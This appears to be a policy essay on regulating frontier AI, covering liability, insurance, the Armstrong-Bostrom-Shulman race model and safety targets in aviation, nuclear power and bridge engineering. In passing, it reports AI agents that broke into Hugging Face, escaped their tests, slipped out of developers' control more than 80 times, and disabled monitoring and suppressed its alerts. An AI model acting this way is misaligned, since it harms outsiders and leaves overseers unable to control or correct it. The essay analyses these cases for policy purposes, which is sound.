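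A government could hold the original developer responsible for predictable changes that others make to its model. The developer would then have to test a version with its refusals removed before publishing the weights. For a model that could help build a biological weapon, this testing might show that nobody can safely publish the weights. Such a rule would need support abroad, because many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies and downloads from foreign websites are hard to block.

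Legislators have good reasons to hesitate before restricting open-weight models. Open weights let independent researchers examine a model without the developer's permission, and they let small companies build products without depending on a few rivals. Most open models are also less capable than the best private ones, so their release adds little danger if defences have had time to adapt. The lag between private and open models helps only if governments use it to prepare. An open model that is unremarkable next to the best private ones can still be the first downloadable model capable of a particular kind of harm.

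### The US federal position

Most frontier developers are American, so a US federal law on frontier AI would reach more of them than any state law. So far Congress has not passed one, though the FRONTIER Act has been proposed. A June 2026 executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models, so developers do not need the federal government's permission to release one. This fits the administration's preference for voluntary measures such as the September accord.

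In December 2025 President Trump also told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. A court would have to strike the law down, or Congress would have to override it, which is called preemption. One can reasonably argue for a single national rule, because following fifty different ones would be expensive. But preemption without a federal replacement would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

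In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

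The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is for a new model. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. Under Anthropic's draft, the release would go ahead, because the government could hardly persuade a court that catastrophe was imminent. If the developer had to prove that the risk was below one in a million, as it might under a system like aircraft certification, it could not release the model on the same evidence. Under the draft, the government would also have to build its case largely from information the developer holds. But putting the burden on the government protects companies from officials who might block a model out of too much caution or for political reasons.

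A company that drafts the law it will have to obey invites suspicion of regulatory capture. Anthropic knows the technology well, and its proposal would let the federal government block models, which it has no power to do today. But the company has an obvious interest in how difficult that power is to use.

A binding federal law became more likely in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judges strong legislation much more likely than before, and notes that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly while groups that favour safety did well. Any bill still needs President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in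 both houses to override a veto.

### Approval before release

Defenders of legislation reply to these criticisms that no dangerous industry became safe without it. Aircraft certification and drug approval are legal requirements, and even the nuclear industry's successful code was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. This does not prove that law alone made these industries safe, because engineering improved over the same period and companies also feared lawsuits, but critics would struggle to name a comparable industry that became safe without legislation.

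Technical guarantees also depend on legislation, because developers don't have to provide them unless the law requires it. Russell and the others who call for them therefore have to deal with national borders, lobbying and the risk of repeal. Their proposal would help most with regulators' lack of knowledge. If the developer has to supply strong, checkable evidence, a small team of officials can look for faults in it instead of searching a complicated model for dangers that nobody has mentioned.

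Opponents object that requiring approval would entrench the largest companies. If approval cost $50 million per model, that would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but half for one with $100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California and New York did by setting their main revenue threshold at $500 million, but a small company might still build a dangerous model. The exemption also makes it harder to dismiss Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 as an attempt to burden smaller rivals, since the law exempts most of them from its main duties.

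Approval would also delay benefits. A model that speeds up medical research might have saved lives during the months it spent under review. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $1 trillion a year and approval takes six months, so the delay costs $500 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, the delay is worthwhile only if approval lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.5 percentage points. This threshold would be much lower for someone who considers human extinction far worse than losing a year's output. People who think the danger is imaginary would reject any delay, since they would see no risk for approval to reduce.

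Whether a legislature should require approval for advanced models also depends on whether examiners can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. An approval process based on poor tests would also give false security, and it would delay models as much as a process based on good ones. There are reasonably good tests for some specific abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, but not for whether a model would try to escape human control. A legislature could start by requiring approval only for the abilities that examiners know how to test, and extend the requirement as the methods improve. Until then, approval would offer little protection against loss of control, the danger that most worries the proponents of guarantees.

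## Economic incentives: liability, insurance and competition

Officials who approve a model have to judge whether its developer has done enough to make it safe, and they often know too little to judge well. Economic incentives leave that judgement to the developer and make carelessness expensive. A company may respond to them even if nobody in it cares about safety for its own sake.

### What customers already pay for

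Markets reward safety when customers suffer the harm themselves and can see who caused it. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will complain, ask for its money back or switch to a rival. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, credits this pressure with making AI products reasonably secure and easy to use, since few people would choose an insecure one. Reliability has improved for the same reason. Some developers also use safety as a selling point. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic emphasises it to attract business customers.

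Tao may be a little generous about security, because buyers often cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one until somebody breaks in. Customers also pay to protect their own data but have much less reason to pay to protect strangers. Hugging Face, for example, suffered a break-in because of a test it had no part in. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and customer complaints will not correct it.

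Developers' research shows a similar pattern. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes a model more helpful to paying users. Only 3% covered systems that are safe by design, for example through formal proofs, and none specifically covered dangers from AI systems interacting with one another. The researchers did not expect reputation, regulation or usefulness to give companies much more reason to study these two subjects.

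Counting papers measures effort imperfectly because companies do not publish everything, and their priorities may have changed since 2024. But the neglect of interacting systems looks unfortunate in hindsight, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together.

### How liability should work

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does to outsiders. Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, the probability of an accident is then *p(x)*, and an accident would do harm worth *h*. If the company has to pay for all the harm, it expects to spend *x + p(x)h* in total. It will keep adding precautions until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar in expected damages:

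−*p′(x)h* = 1

Here *p′(x)* is the change in probability for each extra dollar. It is negative because precautions make accidents less likely. The company stops at the point that is best for society as well, since it is now counting everybody's losses. A single precaution that costs *c* and lowers the probability from *p₀* to *p₁* is worth taking if

*c* < (*p₀* − *p₁*)*h*

For example, a company would spend $1 million to cut the chance of a $200 million accident from 2% to 1%, because that saves it $2 million in expected damages.

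Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand framed the negligence test as a comparison of the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the loss. Negligence is difficult to apply to frontier AI because a court must decide what reasonable care would have been, and experts disagree. Strict liability avoids that question, but the court must still establish who caused the harm and put a monetary value on it.

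### When the harm is bigger than the company

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the harm it may cause. The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects precautions in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, leaving a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. If it can lose at most *w*, and *w* is smaller than *h*, its expected cost is *x + p(x)w*, so it stops adding precautions when −*p′(x)w* = 1. The company takes too little care because it spends another dollar only if that reduces the probability of harm by more than would be needed if it could lose the full *h*.

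Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm from 1% to 0.1%. The reduction of 0.9 percentage points is worth $90 billion to society, nine times the cost. But a company that can lose at most $500 billion gains only 0.9% of that, or $4.5 billion. If it cares only about money, it won't take the precaution.

| Most that the company can lose | What the $10 billion precaution is worth to it |
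|---|---|
| $131 billion | about $1.2 billion |
| $500 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $1.1 trillion | about $10 billion |
| $10 trillion | $90 billion |

The first row is roughly what Anthropic had on hand in the autumn of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company can lose more than its cash, since a disaster would also wipe out the value shareholders place on its future profits. Google's parent company, Alphabet, passed $3 trillion in market value in 2025, so in this example it would have enough at stake to take the precaution. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worse for independent developers than for the largest technology companies. However, a large company could recreate the problem by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

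Switching to a negligence rule helps only slightly. A company that took the precaution would then owe nothing, so it would avoid the whole 1% chance of losing what it has. For the company with $500 billion, that is worth $5 billion, which is still only half of what the precaution costs.

If an AI system caused human extinction, no court could make the developer pay, so the expected damages are zero however likely extinction is. Less extreme disasters could also destroy the courts, the records or the company itself. The developer's owners want to survive, which gives them a reason to be careful that does not depend on the law. But their personal stake is the same whether a disaster would kill a thousand other people or eight billion.

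### The lawsuits of 2026

Several American states have begun to take legal action against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the sale of ChatGPT, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). In August 2026 Alabama's Attorney General opened an investigation, not a lawsuit, by issuing OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face break-in (Alabama Attorney General, 2026).

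California went further on 16 November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give his office details of every incident. The complaint argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is close to the economic argument for liability.

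California is suing OpenAI under its laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, but has not yet proved its allegations. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major developer has identified. The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

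The state's choice of remedies matters because Hugging Face's own losses were probably tiny beside OpenAI's budget, so ordinary damages would have given OpenAI little reason to change. An order to monitor tests properly could prevent a later and larger harm, but the court would need to know what proper monitoring is. Civil penalties are hard to predict because they depend on what the court counts as a violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so the maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control, or $2.5 billion if it counted a misleading promise to each of a million users.

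Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of possible claims for defective products, negligence and failure to warn. Anthropic also disclosed that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information about consumer protection and product safety.

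Nobody yet knows how courts will treat such claims. Anthropic said it is unsettled whether an AI system counts as a product or a service, which affects how easily a victim can win. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company also warned that its contractual limits on liability may not hold for claims about its agents' actions. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers or the users who instruct an agent would be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw.

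Doubt about whether victims would win in court weakens the incentive proportionally. If a company thinks they would win only half the time, the $10 billion precaution is worth $2.25 billion to it instead of $4.5 billion. But uncertainty can also make a cautious company more careful, because it may fear an enormous award. Much depends on whether its managers think about the average case or the worst one.

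A prospectus is weak evidence about how large the risks are. Companies list every danger they can think of, partly so that investors cannot later sue them for hiding one. Mowshowitz, however, thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound like a normal business. A prospectus is also written for investors, which limits what the public can learn from it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

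### Charging for near misses

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the judgment-proof problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an accident shows that a system could easily have done something far worse, courts would charge the company for the harm it caused and add punitive damages that reflect the probability and size of the worse outcome. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement. He would also have courts treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, and apply strict liability to it.

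Charging a company for near misses can make a precaution worth exactly as much to the company as it is to society. If near misses are 50 times as common as the same $10 trillion catastrophe, a careless company has a 50% chance of a near miss and a careful one has a 5% chance. A court could charge $200 billion for each near miss, which is $10 trillion divided by 50. The precaution would then save the company an average of 45% of $200 billion, or $90 billion, which is also its value to society. The company would still exist after a near miss, so it could pay.

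Weil's remedy works only if near misses are common enough. If they were only ten times as common as the catastrophe, the correct charge would be $1 trillion, which a company with $500 billion could not pay. The remedy does nothing about a disaster that comes without warning. The near misses must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. Learning to prevent visible break-ins does not necessarily make a company better at preventing a patient, well-hidden attempt to escape control.

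American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will seldom be lawful. If a court awarded the victim of a break-in $20 million in compensation, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $180 million, about a thousandth of the $200 billion in the example. A legislature might be able to set a higher penalty by creating a public fine for near misses, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

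A judge or jury would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Two honest experts might differ a thousandfold about how close the Hugging Face break-in came to something worse, and the damages would differ just as much. Heavy damages would give companies a strong reason to hide near misses. In aviation, by contrast, pilots who promptly report their own mistakes can often avoid a penalty. A law based on Weil's idea would need to greatly reduce the damages for companies that report an incident themselves and severely punish those that conceal one.

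### Insurance

A government could also require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then pay victims even when the developer could not, and charging careless companies more would restore some of their incentive to be careful. Insurers can also inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or require it to fix a problem first.

Shavell showed in 2005 that compulsory insurance solves the judgment-proof problem if insurers can observe how careful a company is. If they cannot, insurance may make the company less careful, because its premium is the same whatever it does and its own assets are no longer at risk. Insurers would therefore need tests for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, and they have no better tests than regulators do.

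Insurers may also have too little money. In the example, the insurance would have to cover about $1.1 trillion before the precaution paid for itself. The broker Aon put the capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, at roughly $700 billion at the end of 2024, and that has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover even Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

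Insurers have recently been moving away from AI risks. Ordinary business policies used to cover losses from AI because the wording did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 a division of Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, offered them an optional clause that excludes injury and damage arising out of generative AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that one error can repeat across thousands of cases. For instance, a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line could pass a whole run of faulty goods and lead to thousands of identical claims at once. Insurers normally stay solvent because their customers' accidents happen at different times, but copies of one AI system can all fail together.

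Lyons compares this with the early 2000s, when insurers excluded hacking from their ordinary policies and then built a thriving business in special cyber cover. AI insurance could develop in the same way. However, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers disagree about what to cover and that most policies still do not mention AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

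Insurers also need data on past losses to set prices. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits that provides some of this data. It should help insurers price common claims, but they can't estimate the probability of an engineered pandemic from records of deepfakes and copyright disputes.

Nuclear power faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Private insurers would not cover a severe reactor accident in full, and companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous liability. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every American power reactor has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. The two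 layers total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

Money is available to victims quickly, and in the most serious cases they do not have to prove negligence. But the limit writes a form of judgment-proofness into law, because companies are not liable for damage above it. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, nearly twelve times the American limit. Like the industry's safety code, the scheme is backed by a strong regulator, so nobody can tell whether it would be enough alone.

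*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar scheme for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable up to a limit and would have to carry insurance, and victims would claim only from the developer, not from its suppliers. The shared layer may be the most useful part to copy. Suppose six developers each promised to contribute $200 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. If one was careless, the other five would together have $1 trillion at risk, and the precaution would save them $9 billion in expected payments. It would also save the careless company $4.5 billion, for a total of $13.5 billion, more than the precaution costs.

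The group would then have a financial reason to insist on it, much as the owners of American reactors had a reason to watch each other after Three Mile Island. Its members would need to see inside one another's laboratories, which competing companies dislike, and few of them could promise $200 billion. They already have some shared interest. Ortutay reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry. But rivals would share that loss, so it gives each company less reason to take care than a loss it bears alone.

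### Racing

A cautious company can lose business to competitors before any court or insurer rewards its caution. Anthropic delayed training a model by more than a month for security reasons, and Almazora reports that the company warned investors that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead. Its third-quarter sales were $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, up 45% in three months. If a one-month delay pushed that growth back by a month, the quarter's sales would be about $2 billion lower, but the company would lose far more if it fell behind permanently.

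Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, *n* teams try to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that the world avoids disaster. When *μ* is large, ability matters more in the race than willingness to cut corners.

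A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose nobody knows any team's ability, including their own, and everyone has chosen the same *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ/μ*. Each time this turns a rival's victory into its own, it gains *es*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of a safe outcome falls by *δ*. Gain and loss balance when *es/μ* = 1/*n*, so all the teams choose

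*s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

Doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves safety once safety has fallen below its maximum.

A team's choice of *s* depends on what it knows about the teams' abilities. A team that knows only its own ability *a* chooses *s* = *a*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the greatest risks. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, with the same maximum. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would prefer to cut corners and overtake it. The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5.

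| Number of teams | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more information makes the race more dangerous. In every row, the danger does rise when teams learn their own capabilities. The effect of then learning about rivals depends on the model's parameters. Here it reduces the danger slightly, because a leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful and still win. With two teams and *μ* = 2, it raises the danger from about 19% to 23%. Developers constantly publish their models' test scores, so their situation is closer to the right-hand column than to the left.

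The model is too simple for its percentages to serve as forecasts. It has a single winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, several companies sell powerful systems at the same time, and any of them could have an accident. The model also treats safety purely as a delay, although some safety work makes products better. Its teams cannot sign agreements, learn from near misses or answer to a government, and they know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers may underestimate the risk, which would increase the danger.

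The model is more useful for showing what might help: fewer competitors, a way of sharing the benefits so that losing hurts less, and agreements that bind every team. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. A company in the model would behave similarly.

### When nobody knows whose AI it was

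Omohundro's central objection to liability in *Regulating AGI* is that a victim can only sue someone who can be found. Courts have to know who created a system and who changed it afterwards. People have downloaded Meta's open Llama models more than a billion times, by Meta's count, and anyone can alter them on ordinary hardware. An attacker can use such a model anonymously or make the attack look like somebody else's work. Omohundro expects future systems to be able to break into the computers that hold the evidence and erase it.

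If victims can trace an attack to its source with probability *t*, a precaution is worth only *t*(*p₀* − *p₁*)*w* to the company. When they can trace one attack in ten, the $4.5 billion in the earlier example falls to $450 million. The textbook remedy is to multiply the damages by 1/*t*, so that the company pays ten times the harm when it is caught. But a company that cannot afford to pay for the harm itself cannot pay the multiplied damages either.

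The incidents of 2026 give some support to both sides. Investigators connected the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI within days, and Anthropic notified everyone affected when its models broke out of their tests. A company that runs a model on its own computers has records, and outsiders know which company to subpoena. Anthropic also found no evidence that its models had tried to evade oversight, so those cases did not involve the kind of concealment that Omohundro fears. According to Boone, however, Bonta points to a report from OpenAI that agents working inside the company were able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Such agents may also be able to destroy evidence.

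Omohundro suggests that models and the content they produce could carry signed records of their origin, as some cameras now sign photographs to prove that nobody has altered them. Cloud companies could create the records, and social networks, email services and drone makers could refuse anything without one. This would restore liability wherever those companies control access, but Omohundro accepts that it works only on the tracked part of the internet. It would do little against someone who runs an altered model at home and attacks a hospital's network directly. He would rather prevent harm through contracts that computers enforce by checking proofs.

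The law can also assign liability when no one knows which company caused the harm. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had been harmed by a drug their mothers took in pregnancy, but many companies had sold identical versions and the women could not tell which one had made theirs. California's highest court allowed them to claim damages from the makers in proportion to their market shares. Courts or legislators could treat open models in a similar way. The incentive to take precautions would be weaker, since a developer with a fifth of the market would reduce its own liability by only a fifth of the damages its precautions prevented. Models also differ far more than pills made to the same formula, so it would be harder to justify making a careful developer pay for harm caused by a careless one's model.

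Omohundro's objection is therefore strong for deliberate misuse of open models and fairly weak for accidents at companies that keep their models private. It applies to fines and prison sentences as much as to damages, because they too depend on finding the culprit afterwards. But developers normally release open models under their own names, so a government could identify and charge them at release, through a tax or a deposit based on the expected harm. For a model with a 0.1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the charge would be $1 billion, provided that officials could estimate this probability.

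## How other high-stakes engineering fields establish safety

A charge based on expected harm works only if officials can estimate how likely a disaster is. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have made such estimates for decades, which is one reason Russell and others want AI developers to follow these industries' example. Medicines and bridges also need approval before the public uses them, but under different rules. The table compares the four in the United States.

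| | What the maker must show before use | Who decides | Numerical target | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | No single failure is catastrophic, and catastrophic combinations are extremely improbable | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | About 10^-9 per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | Independent investigation, compulsory repairs, sometimes grounding |
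| Nuclear reactor | The plant can withstand specified accidents, and several barriers hold back radiation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Guideline of about 10^-4 core-damage accidents per reactor-year | Inspection, new rules for similar plants, sometimes shutdown |
| Medicine | In controlled trials, benefits outweigh risks for a stated use | Food and Drug Administration | No fixed limit | New warnings, further studies, sometimes withdrawal |
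| Bridge | Strength exceeds expected loads by the margins in a design code | The owner, usually a public authority, relying on licensed engineers | About 2 × 10^-4 over 75 years for a main component | Investigation, inspection of similar bridges, revision of the code |

### Where the numbers come from

The FAA sorts failures in an airliner's systems by the harm they could do. A catastrophic failure would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for failures that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for those that would significantly reduce safety margins.

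The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the 1960s, when British officials were certifying Concorde. They reckoned that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that hazards in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk:

10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9

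These inputs were rough estimates. The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service, and it warns that the figure is not an accident-rate goal. Concorde had a fatal crash in 2000, when a burst tyre led to a fuel leak and a fire. The whole fleet had made only about 80,000 flights by then.

The FAA requires aircraft manufacturers to assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to show that the aircraft would survive. A calculated probability of 10^-9 is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

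The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts from the risk to people living near a reactor. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues explain in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016) that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of sudden accidental death. Roughly 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year, so the limit is an added risk of about 1 in 2 million a year. There is a similar limit for cancer. Because these risks depend on factors such as the weather and the speed of an evacuation, the NRC mostly uses a simpler measure, the frequency of accidents that badly damage the reactor's core.

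The core-damage figure is a guideline, not a formal safety goal of the NRC. The agency's 1986 safety policy did not contain one, and its advisers proposed 10^-4 per reactor-year the following year, according to NRC (1997). In 2000 the commissioners declined to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal in its own right, as an NRC staff paper records. Officials use the 10^-4 figure when a plant wants to change its equipment or procedures. A lecture by Kadak (2008) lists it alongside a guideline of 10^-5 for large, early releases of radiation.

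At the guideline rate of 10^-4 core-damage accidents per reactor-year, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have one about every 23 years. Siu and colleagues discuss a count of six such accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, a rate of about 4 × 10^-4, but object that such counts treat very different reactors as interchangeable. Three of the six happened at Fukushima in 2011, after a single tsunami. Counting Fukushima once gives 2.6 × 10^-4, but with only four events the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7 × 10^-4 and 7 × 10^-4, which is too wide a range to show whether reactors meet the guideline.

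Bridge engineers treat both strength and load as uncertain. They measure safety with a reliability index:

β = (*R* − *S*) / √(*σ_R*² + *σ_S*²)

Here *R* is the average strength, *S* is the average of the heaviest load the bridge will carry, and *σ_R* and *σ_S* are their standard deviations. If strength averages 200 units with a standard deviation of 20, and load averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, then β is 100/25 = 4. If both are normally distributed, the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000. The American highway code aims for β = 3.5 in main components. Engineers usually increase the expected loads and reduce the expected strengths by factors in the code that were chosen to reach this target, rather than calculating β for each bridge.

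The targets for aircraft and reactors are closer than they look. If an airliner had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit of 10^-9 per flight hour, and flew 3,000 hours a year, its yearly risk of catastrophe from system failures would be 3 × 10^-4. The reactor guideline for core damage is a third of that, although core damage need not kill anybody. Both risks are thousands of times higher than the yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million that Russell suggested for AI. Society tolerates these higher risks because a crash or a meltdown does limited damage.

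### Why testing alone cannot show such low rates

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, testers need a test so long that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

By the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour requires about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That would take a single unit about 340,000 years, or a thousand units running day and night about 340 years.

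In 1993 the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined this problem for flight-control programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that failure rate, testers running one copy of a program would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

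Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug that testing finds and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of a wrong answer on any given input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the improvement continued at that rate, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

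To make software more reliable, three teams could write the same program separately, and the computer could take a majority vote. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is about 10^-8 per hour. If the failures are not independent, the rate could be as high as 1% per hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For very reliable programs, longer tests would not show whether failures are independent, because a shared fault that appears once in 10 million hours would probably stay hidden through a century of testing.

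Later specialists have not overcome these limits. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

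Medicine relies mostly on testing to establish that drugs are safe, but testing can miss serious harms. A large trial might give a new drug to 3,000 people. If none of them has a particular side effect, the statistical rule of three implies only that the effect probably occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. Harm that resembles ordinary illness is even harder to detect. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The drug had been on sale since 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it.

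### What fills the gap

Physical theory lets engineers learn a great deal from a few tests. Before an airliner enters service, its maker shows that the wing can bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in flight. Testing one wing can be enough because every copy uses the same metal and shape, and a wing that survives a heavy load will survive a lighter one. Software lacks this regularity, so a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them.

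Redundancy makes very low failure rates possible with ordinary parts. If two systems fail independently, each in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour with probability 10^-10. But suppose one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both systems, such as a fire or a maintenance error. The probability of losing both is then about 10^-7, a thousand times higher. Aircraft engineers therefore look for shared causes separately, for example by checking what else runs through the same part of the aircraft. NRC guidance describes how to defend against common-cause failure by preventing the cause or removing whatever links the systems. It also warns plants not to rely too heavily on "programmatic activities", such as extra procedures, to make up for weaker engineered protection. Russell makes a similar complaint about AI, where safety currently depends mostly on social safeguards.

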